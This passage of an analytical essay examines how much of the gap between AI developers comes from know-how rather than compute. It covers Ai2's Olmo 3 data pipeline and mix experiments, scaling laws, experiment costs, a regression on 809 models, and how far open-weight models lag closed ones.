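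Some faults are so rare per chip that a small team would hardly ever see them. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent data corruption, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a team training on 384 GPUs would see one about every thirteen month-long runs, too seldom to get much practice. Other problems occur only on large clusters. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused or restarted together, the power demand of Meta's data centre could swing by tens of megawatts. Large clusters are also hard to experiment on. Salpekar and colleagues could not repeat their restart measurements often enough to remove the noise, because each test took up so much of the cluster.

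Engineers can practice some of this work on smaller clusters. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs of a few hundred GPUs to test its diagnostic software, which identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. It used only 256 GPUs to check whether letting groups of GPUs drop out would harm the model, and extrapolated the result to larger runs. The Kimi team discovered its exploding attention scores in a model about a twentieth the size of the final one. Practice also helps at any scale, and Hugging Face thinks a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year.

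Some of this know-how comes only from training at large scale, but only developers training at that scale need it. A group with a few hundred GPUs can restart failed jobs by hand and lose a few per cent of its time. A state that wants to train on 100,000 GPUs has to learn to recover quickly from failures, and will lose computing time to its mistakes while it learns. On Meta's figures, a state that used the older method would spend 44% of its time on useful training instead of 80%, so its run would take about 1.8 times as long.

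## Data pipelines and the experiments that choose a recipe

Poor training text can produce a weak model even if the cluster runs for weeks without a fault. The leading companies reveal little about how they prepare their text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory, publishes almost everything, including its data, code, logs and checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model performed nearly as well as Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on about a sixth as many tokens, though it was never at the frontier.

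### From web pages to clean text

Ai2 started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages. After extracting the text from each page, it had 252.6 billion documents. It then used simple rules to drop pages that were from blocked sites, very short or very long, full of symbols or repeated phrases, or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the total.

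Most of those were duplicates. Ai2 removed exact copies (67% of the documents), then near-copies (23% of the rest), then long passages that recurred across pages, such as standard footers, which left 9.7 billion documents. Deciding how many copies to remove is hard. A model learns little from text it has already seen several times, but pages that many sites copy tend to be slightly better than average, so removing every copy also discards some evidence of quality. Ai2 removed nearly all the copies and later deliberately repeated the best pages.

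Ai2 trained a small program to score web pages for quality. It used public collections of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones, so "quality" here means resemblance to a helpful answer. A second program sorted the pages into 24 topics. Ai2 then divided each topic into 20 quality bands, which let it set how much of the training data came from each of the 480 groups.

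### Choosing the mix

The cleaned pool held 9.3 trillion tokens, including text from 108 million mostly academic PDFs that Ai2 had collected itself. The final mix was very different from the pool.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
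| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers with mathematical notation | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

Ai2 chose these proportions largely by experiment. It trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different random proportions, with about five models for every source or topic. It then measured how well each model predicted the right answers to test questions, in bits per byte:

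bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the right answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

If a model gives the correct four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, it scores 1 bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1/4, the score falls to 0.5, and lower is better. Tiny models get most questions wrong whatever their training, so their ordinary test scores are close to chance, but bits per byte still shows which model gives the right answer a higher probability. Training loss can't replace this measure when the models are trained on different data. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages simply because Wikipedia is easier to predict.

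For each task, Ai2 fitted a formula that predicted the score from the proportions, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. It ruled out mixes that would repeat any source more than about four to seven times. On a model with a billion parameters, the new mix of web topics improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte. Scores got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but none by more than 0.035.

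This search took little compute. By the rule for training compute, each tiny model took 6 × (3 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10⁹), or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training 120 such models for the 24 web topics would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly two days' work for a single GPU running at 40% of its rated speed (tiny models usually reach a lower percentage). Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 16,000 times as many operations.

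### Late data and rewritten text

The order of the data matters too. Ai2 had already reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) that specialised data improved the model significantly when it came late in training. A few billion tokens of excellent mathematics would have little effect if spread among six trillion, so Ai2 kept such sources for a shorter second stage of 100 billion tokens, called midtraining.

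To test a candidate source for this stage, Ai2 continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion tokens of web text. It compared this model with one that had continued training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, Ai2 considered 25 sources, ran 80 such tests and kept five.

Language models had written much of the material that Ai2's experiments selected. Another team had used a model to rewrite good mathematical web pages, but the result had a restrictive licence, so Ai2 ran the same published instructions through a different model. Its version raised the score on a mathematics test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, a somewhat smaller dataset. When Ai2 copied a similar set of rewritten code, however, 5 billion tokens of the copy raised the score on a programming test by only 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for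 the original. The method was public both times, but Ai2 could find out how well each copy worked only by testing it.

Rewriting can also make text worse. Ai2 tried five kinds of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, and four of them did worse than ordinary web pages. Even useful data can look useless if its format is wrong, and a team that looks only at the test score might throw it away. When Ai2 included the markers that open and close chat messages, the score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49 to 0 because the model had begun to put the markers in its answers, which made the answers unreadable to the scoring program.

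No experiment can settle which abilities a developer should want. A model trained on a mix rich in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 61 on Ai2's mathematics tests and 66 on its general question-answering tests, while one trained on a mix without them scored 28 and 73. Ai2's final mix produced scores of 57 and 73, close to the best score on each set of tests, but it took five rounds of full-length trials to find. Hugging Face faced the same trade-off with SmolLM3. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog summary of Hugging Face's playbook, raising code from 10% to 25% of the mix hurt the model's English scores so much that the team reversed the change.

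### Scaling laws and gains that disappear

Architecture and training settings go through similar tests. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model with a billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. This took a day and a half on one server with eight GPUs, which would cost about $600 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use.

To predict what will happen in a larger run, developers train models of several sizes and fit a curve to the results, known as a scaling law. DeepMind researchers published the best-known form in 2022:

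L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the experiments. Developers use such curves to compare recipes and to decide how large a model to train on a given budget.

A single small test can lead developers to pick the wrong recipe. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is 1.00 / C^0.050 with an old recipe and 0.97 / C^0.045 with a new one, where C is the compute relative to the small test. At C = 1, the new recipe is 3% better. The curves cross at about C = 440, and at C = 10,000 the old recipe is better by about 1.5%. Tests at several sizes could reveal the difference in slope, but only if the noise is smaller than the effect. Ai2's tiny models used about two million times less compute than the final run. Even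 the billion-parameter models it used to check the mix needed nearly 2,000 times less.

A reversal can also have a simpler cause, which is that the full run has to repeat data that the test did not. Suppose mathematical web pages make up 25% of a mix, and 34 billion tokens of them are available. A test on 100 billion tokens would use 25 billion of these without repeating any. The full run would need almost 1.5 trillion, so the model would see each page more than 40 times. Ai2 built a limit on repetition into its search for this reason.

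Some gains also don't show up in small models, and some tests are too noisy to detect any gains. Ai2 collected 23,000 scores from 70 models to see which tests ranked models alike, and measured how much scores jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. It dropped some yes-or-no tests because models tended to swing from answering mostly "yes" to mostly "no". Building a reliable set of tests takes judgement, but Ai2 has also published the set it built.

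It is hard to tell from public reports how often gains in small experiments vanish at scale. Hugging Face says this happened with some of its own promising ablations. Its rule of thumb is that a team can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, while a change that helps needs a longer test. The first half of that rule may be too strong, because Hugging Face also notes that training on scientific papers can hurt small models in particular. A small test might therefore reject text that a larger model could use.

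### Lists of failed ideas

Ai2 learned from its mathematics tests that 20 of the 25 sources were not worth including. If every test used the 7-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, the 80 tests took about 29,000 GPU-hours, or $58,000 at the same price. Someone with the list of rejected sources could skip most of that expense. At full scale, knowing to leave out just one source might save months.

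Developers seldom publish these lists. Companies gain nothing by helping rivals avoid mistakes, and researchers find successes easier to publish. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a bug can make a good idea look bad, as happened with Arcee's z-loss penalty. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an earlier Ai2 model, is an exception. It reports that adding Reddit posts and a collection of instructions called Flan brought no consistent gain, and that the team had no strong intuition why.

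But for Olmo 3, Ai2 turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and used them in midtraining, where they raised a general knowledge score by about 3 points. Flan also helped at that stage. A rival who had ruled out both sources because of the earlier result would have missed these gains. A list of failures is most useful to someone who also knows how each test was set up, which is one reason to hire the people who ran the tests.

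### What the experiments cost

Hugging Face has published figures for all the compute used in pre-training and midtraining SmolLM3. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, and experiments and debugging took another 161,280, or 58% as much. More than 100 ablations used 115,200 of those additional hours, and the restart and the search for the shared-seed bug used the rest. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments and debugging together cost about $320,000. The published cost of Olmo 3, $2.75 million for 56 days of training on up to 1,024 GPUs, excludes the earlier research. Ai2 had developed that recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

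Companies that release many models spend a larger share on work other than final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares three developers using earlier Epoch estimates for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

| Developer | R&D compute spending over about a year | Share spent on final runs of released models |
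|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remaining 77–90% paid for synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as ablations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. The figure for MiniMax is especially uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated final-run spending. Without its video models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%.

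Followers should need fewer experiments if they can copy what the leaders learned. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes more firmly from the same figures that copying has not removed the cost of experiments. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show how much more the experiments would have cost without copying.

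### The compute behind 36 innovations

Inventing a technique often takes far less compute than these budgets suggest. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it. About half took less compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and about half needed no more hardware than one server with eight H100 GPUs. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine, less than Ai2 would need for 120 of its tiny models.

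Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute. Many of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to find out whether the result was as good. But they often needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's stored numbers across GPUs, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. But his totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. He also gives each innovation equal weight, although the transformer mattered far more than most. Among innovations that did need training runs, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s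 by 2028.

These results are compatible with the spending figures. A few researchers with one server can come up with a good idea and show that it works in a small model, but a frontier developer has to find out which of hundreds of such ideas still help in a large model and when combined with each other.

### Data and environments for post-training

Pre-training text is mostly available on the web. Post-training needs material that is scarce there, but much less of it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training total.

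Some of this material consists of answers that specialists, such as doctors or programmers, write or correct. For reinforcement learning (RL), developers need tasks they can grade. If a task has no known answer or test, another model can grade the attempt using a marking scheme. An RL environment also gives the model somewhere to act. It might be a copy of a software project with a bug to fix, and a program that resets the project after each attempt and scores the outcome.

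Developers can buy all of these. Firms such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor recruit specialists to write and grade examples, and newer firms such as Mechanize build environments. The newsletter ChinaTalk found in MiniMax's stock-market prospectus that the company outsources its data labelling. Buyers and suppliers keep most contracts private, so outsiders cannot easily tell what good material costs or how much of it is exclusive to one customer. A supplier's files are worth stealing because they can reveal what its customers are trying to teach their models.

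Stronger models can replace some specialists. Ai2 wrote programs that generated problems and checked the answers, and paid for OpenAI models to produce worked reasoning. One set of this reasoning raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics test and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests. Two or three engineers could build such a set without hiring experts, but only for subjects where a program can check the answers or a model can already produce them.

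A buyer with enough money still has to know what to order. A model learns little from tasks at which it always succeeds or always fails, so their difficulty has to suit that particular model. A grader that accepts bad answers trains the model to give them. Data also needs thorough checking. Ai2 found complete sets of benchmark questions inside Flan and other popular free collections, and some scores fell noticeably after it removed them. A buyer who had not checked would have believed that the data had made the model better. Ai2 wrote its own software to find the overlaps, and the first version missed one well-known test entirely.

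The buyer must then get the RL run to work. Ettinger and colleagues say theory gives less guidance here than in pre-training, so Ai2 ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings. Better engineering made its RL training four times as fast, and another 21 days on 224 GPUs improved the model further. Epoch AI thinks developers who train on a stronger model's outputs will probably still need their own environments and RL runs. A well-funded newcomer could therefore buy the material quickly, but would need months of trials and a few capable engineers to use it well.

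### Knowledge or compute

Much of a data recipe is a record of experimental results. Once Ai2 had paid to find its proportions, anyone could copy them from a table. A team without the table could repeat the search without meeting the people who first did it. A data recipe differs in this way from the TEA laser. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent release, for chips made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, that also includes the data mixtures, code and checkpoints from every stage. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3.

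However, recipes have to be reworked. The mix of web topics that helped Ai2 in pre-training brought no improvement in midtraining, and a team that adopts a new architecture or trains a much larger model has to answer many of the same questions again. The team also has to choose which few of the possible experiments to run and recognise when a result is wrong. More compute can make up for poor choices, up to a point, because a team that can run 500 tests needs less judgement than one that can run 50.

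Compute does not fully explain differences in performance either. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares open models on the same tests. Qwen 3's 8-billion-parameter model used nearly seven times the training compute of the smaller Olmo 3 and scored 67 in mathematics, against Olmo 3's 55. But Moonshot's Kimi Linear scored 69 with less than half of Olmo 3's compute. Kimi Linear is a mixture-of-experts model with far more total parameters, and its training data differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from skill.

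Coding agents are also turning some of the researchers' work into a computing cost. OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If agents can also choose and interpret experiments well, developers will be able to pay for computing to get some of the judgement they now have to hire researchers for.

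A developer with a fixed target can avoid most of this expense. A small group that wanted to match Olmo 3 could skip the experiments and repeat the published run for a few million dollars, or download the finished model for free. A state that wanted to overtake the leading companies would have no recipe to copy, and would have to pay for experiments at a scale where each mistake is expensive. Those companies' budgets are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times what MiniMax had spent on R&D compute in a year.

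## How much of the gap between developers is know-how

The leading AI companies have more chips than the companies behind them and more experience using them. It is hard to tell which advantage keeps them ahead, and people who know the industry well disagree.

### Secrets, teams and compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put most weight on secrets. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the breakthroughs then under way "will matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster" within a few years. He estimated that better methods made training about three times as efficient each year. Companies published most of these methods until about 2022, so a developer's results depended mainly on how much money it could raise. Then the leading companies stopped publishing. Aschenbrenner thought their secrets were leaking anyway, often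 at parties in San Francisco. If the companies stopped the leaks, he argued, a few American developers would accumulate years of improvements and pull far ahead.

The secrets Aschenbrenner had in mind are mostly explicit knowledge. He compared them to those of trading firms, where a competitor could learn enough in an hour's conversation to destroy a firm's advantage. Others doubt that hearing the idea is enough. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the investor Alessio Fanelli said experience still matters "a lot" once an idea is out, because a developer also needs people who can run the idea on a large cluster.

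Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, thinks a developer's lasting advantage is its team. "Moats created by closed source are temporary," he said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said his company's moat was its staff, who build up know-how as they work together: "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." He seems to have kept this view. In leaked minutes of a meeting with investors, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026), he describes his staff as "regular people" whose strength is teamwork. DeepSeek gives its models away, so Liang has reason to emphasize the value of its staff.

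Even Liang did not think a good team was enough. In the 2024 interview he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on exports of advanced chips, not money. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to the design and training of the model and another factor of two to the data.

Epoch AI took the opposite side in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, concluding that "compute is the biggest factor for which companies can compete at the capabilities frontier". It considers a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If both companies can use a new technique, the gap stays tenfold, so the follower can catch up only through something that helps it more than the leader. Copying doesn't clearly help the follower more, because the leader can copy too, especially if the follower publishes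 its work. A shortage of chips may push the follower to invent more, but the leader can run more experiments, and some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI expects training on the leader's outputs to help the follower most, though probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. It says that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change its conclusion.

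The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly methods spread. A technique that cuts the compute needed by 90% gives a developer the same advantage as having ten times as many chips, but only until competitors have it too.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure each influence in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and an estimate of training compute from the rule C = 6 × N × D. They left out ten reasoning models, which use a lot of extra compute when answering.

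They adjusted each score for lucky guesses and converted it to log-odds. If y is the score as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)), so a score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1, and 88% about 2. This is useful because scores level off as they approach 100%, whereas log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The regression was

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

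The period term measures progress that all developers shared. The developer term measures a developer's lasting advantage over the baseline of small developers. The residual is whatever made a model better or worse than its compute, date and developer would predict.

Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, developer effects explained 14%, and 47% was unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%. When Mertens and colleagues split those 122 into larger and smaller models, developer effects explained up to 34%. Part of that increase arises because models of similar size differ less in compute, so other factors account for a larger share of the variation.

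At the frontier, compute mattered more. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of the first period's best model and 88% of the performance of the last period's. They also looked at the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%. The table gives the contributions to each change, in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
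|---|---|---|
| Scores | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times more | About 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The extra compute alone would have raised the best score by more than it actually rose. OpenAI's developer effect was only slightly larger than Meta's, and GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models. For small models, shared progress and developers' own methods made up for a fiftyfold cut in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that companies have a "secret sauce", but that it does more to improve small models than to advance the frontier. They doubt that any company or country could keep a lead without more compute than its rivals.

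### Converting an advantage into compute

Because the equation adds developer effects to the effect of compute, it is possible to convert one into the other. The conversion is

M = 10^(developer effect / 0.789)

M is how many times as much compute a small developer would need to get the same score. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives an M of 10^0.357, or 2.3. For Microsoft's effect of 1.407, Mertens and colleagues give a factor of 60.5. By the same conversion of the residuals, among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

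The differences in test scores are smaller than these factors suggest. A 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to 1.27 in log-odds, or the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. The factors are also uncertain. DeepSeek's effect has a standard error of 0.224, and OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692. Neither effect is clearly different from zero, and the same is true for Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's effect converts to a factor of about 10, which is 4.6 times DeepSeek's. That ratio is close to Liang's estimate of four, but with errors this large the match could easily be due to chance. The regression is better evidence that developers differ than of which frontier developer is most skilled.

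A high factor doesn't always reflect skill, either. Microsoft's models in these years were mostly the small Phi models, which it trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training the result on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. By the usual rule, training 4.2 billion parameters on 94 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. Mertens and colleagues use the same figure, so they seem to have left out the larger model, which Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. Including it would add about 7 × 10²³ operations, several times what Google's Flan-UL2 took. Nvidia achieved the fiftyfold saving because it already had the larger model, so a newcomer starting from scratch couldn't have matched it.

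Developers can also raise their scores by choosing training data that resembles the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, compute still mattered most at the frontier, but the spread between a developer's better and worse models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had focused on mathematics. The residual therefore includes decisions about what a model is for, as well as luck and skill.

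### Know-how that the regression counts as compute

The biggest uncertainty in the frontier result is how much compute GPT-4.5 used. OpenAI has not published a figure, so Mertens and colleagues rely on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released five months later, at 5 × 10²⁶ and marks that estimate as speculative. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were ten times lower and the slope stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the improvement.

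Mertens and colleagues also ran the analysis without these outside estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. Compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5, but their table contains an error. It gives a total change of 2.5, while the contributions add up to 1.2 and the two scores imply 1.8.

A more basic problem is that the regression counts some know-how as compute. The rule C = 6 × N × D counts only the arithmetic that goes into the finished model. A team that runs its chips closer to their rated speed, or loses less time to failures, as Meta did on 100,000 GPUs, can do more training on the same chips. The regression attributes that gain to scale, although it comes from better engineering.

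The data also include only models that were finished, published and tested. Suppose ten teams have the same chips, but only five know how to train a large model. Those five publish models with similar scores, and the other five give up. In a regression on the published models, know-how would explain almost none of the variation in scores, even though it determined which teams had a model at all. Know-how can therefore be essential even if it explains only a small share of the variation. A small share means that the developers who succeeded differed less in know-how than in compute.

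The small developers in the baseline are a poor guide to what a newcomer can do. According to Mertens and colleagues, 770 of the models on their main source, a public leaderboard, derive from only 211 base models. Many entries are another developer's open-weight model with some further training, and the analysis gives each one the token count of its base model. A few people who further trained one of Meta's models could appear in the data as a developer with a respectable score for its compute, even though Meta did the pre-training.

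The study's average rate of shared progress looks reasonable, but the timing it implies does not. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, so the rate is about 3.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates, which range from just under threefold to fourfold a year. In the study's regression, however, all of the progress came before the last period, whose effect (0.692) was no larger than that of the middle one (0.702).

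It may not even be possible to divide the credit between methods and compute, because the value of some methods depends on how much compute the developer has. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises work by MIT FutureTech, Mertens and Thompson's group. That work attributes 91% of the efficiency gains, at the scale of the largest runs of 2025, to two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Companies published both techniques years ago, so they help to explain progress over time but not why one frontier developer is ahead of another.

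### Similar scores with very different compute

Most of the models in the study predate large-scale RL. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The difference is clearer in newer models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and lists estimated training compute beside some of the scores.

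| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 with about 1/120 of the compute. It came out five months later, but shared progress of 3.5-fold a year would account for a factor of only about 1.7 over that time. Epoch AI thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently, and Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's compute could be well off. In a less extreme case, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute.

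These comparisons count against the simple view that compute alone determines how capable a model is. A developer can evidently use a tenth of the leading companies' compute in its final training run and still produce a model close to the frontier of a few months earlier. But the comparisons leave out the compute each company spent on experiments. They also don't show that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had better know-how than the American companies, because both Chinese companies may have trained on the outputs of stronger models.

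Meta's record partly supports each view. Its report on Llama 3.1 describes mostly conventional methods, and the model came close to the best closed models of mid-2024 with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that the leaders had few valuable secrets at that time. Meta's next model family, Llama 4, fell behind even though the company had plenty of chips, and Meta recovered only after it hired a new team.

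### How quickly reasoning models spread

A second way to measure the barrier is how long others take to match a new model. The best-documented case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used RL to train the model to work through a problem at length before answering. It published the results and a general description, but not the training recipe.

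DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model, R1, that November. It released the full model and its weights on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is 4 × 10²⁵. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025.

Release dates can be misleading, though. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of the next five months on other things, such as scaling up training, testing the model and choosing when to release it. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, so other developers may have been further behind than the dates suggest.

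Knowing that the method worked was a large part of what the followers needed, much as knowing that a bomb was possible helped later bomb programmes, but they already had the rest. DeepSeek had a strong pre-trained model to start from, and its engineers had probably run the company's own data centre since 2019, according to the investor Kevin Xu in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next*. An experienced team took four months to reproduce a new method, but a team that had never trained a large model would have had to learn pre-training first.

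R1 also matched o1 more closely on tests than in use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work. They think that has changed with recent Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. By that standard, the followers needed well over a year rather than four months.

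Biology offers a similar case. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any rival, but described the design only in outline. A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Epoch AI, reading the scores off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold at 80% and AlphaFold 2 at 90%, and estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute. The academics achieved most of AlphaFold 2's performance without DeepMind's unpublished know-how, though they were already specialists in predicting protein shapes.

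### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI regularly measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag is longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's running list of results, *Open-weight models*, put it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026. In October it gave six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown since May. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched.

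The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag looks almost half as long on public tests as on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can't prepare for questions they have never seen. But private tests may exaggerate the lag, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

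A lag in months also differs from a gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, a score a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. If the leaders make a sudden jump, the gap in scores widens at once, but the lag grows only as time passes without an open model reaching the new level.

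A rough calculation shows what a lag of four months implies. Let k be how many times less effective compute the follower has, where effective compute is raw compute multiplied by efficiency. Let g be the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. Then

lag in years = log(k) / log(g)

Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows by a factor g of 12. A follower with a tenth of the compute and the same efficiency would be about 11 months behind. If the actual lag is four months, the gap in effective compute, k, is only about 2.3, so the follower must have made up the remaining factor of about four in some other way, such as better engineering or training on the leader's outputs. We can calculate this combined effect from the lag, but not how much of it is due to know-how.

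Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for the training run. With a total lag of four months, that would leave one month to understand the methods, test them and prepare the data. The best open-weight developers are therefore probably working on similar ideas at the same time, using know-how they already have, rather than waiting for each release and copying it.

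Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. On Epoch AI's figures, they are only four months ahead of the best open-weight developers. The secrets may have leaked, or others may have found the same methods independently. Closed companies may also delay releasing their best models for longer than outsiders realise, in which case the true lag is longer.

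The four-month figure understates the delay a typical developer faces, because each measurement uses only the best open-weight model available at the time, out of dozens of attempts. The developers that produce these models have trained several generations of models, on clusters far too expensive for a small group. A newcomer could take years to train an equally good model, or never manage it.

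## What papers, open code and AI agents pass on

A newcomer that has not spent years training its own models has to start with what others publish, and can now ask AI agents to help with the rest.

### What developers publish

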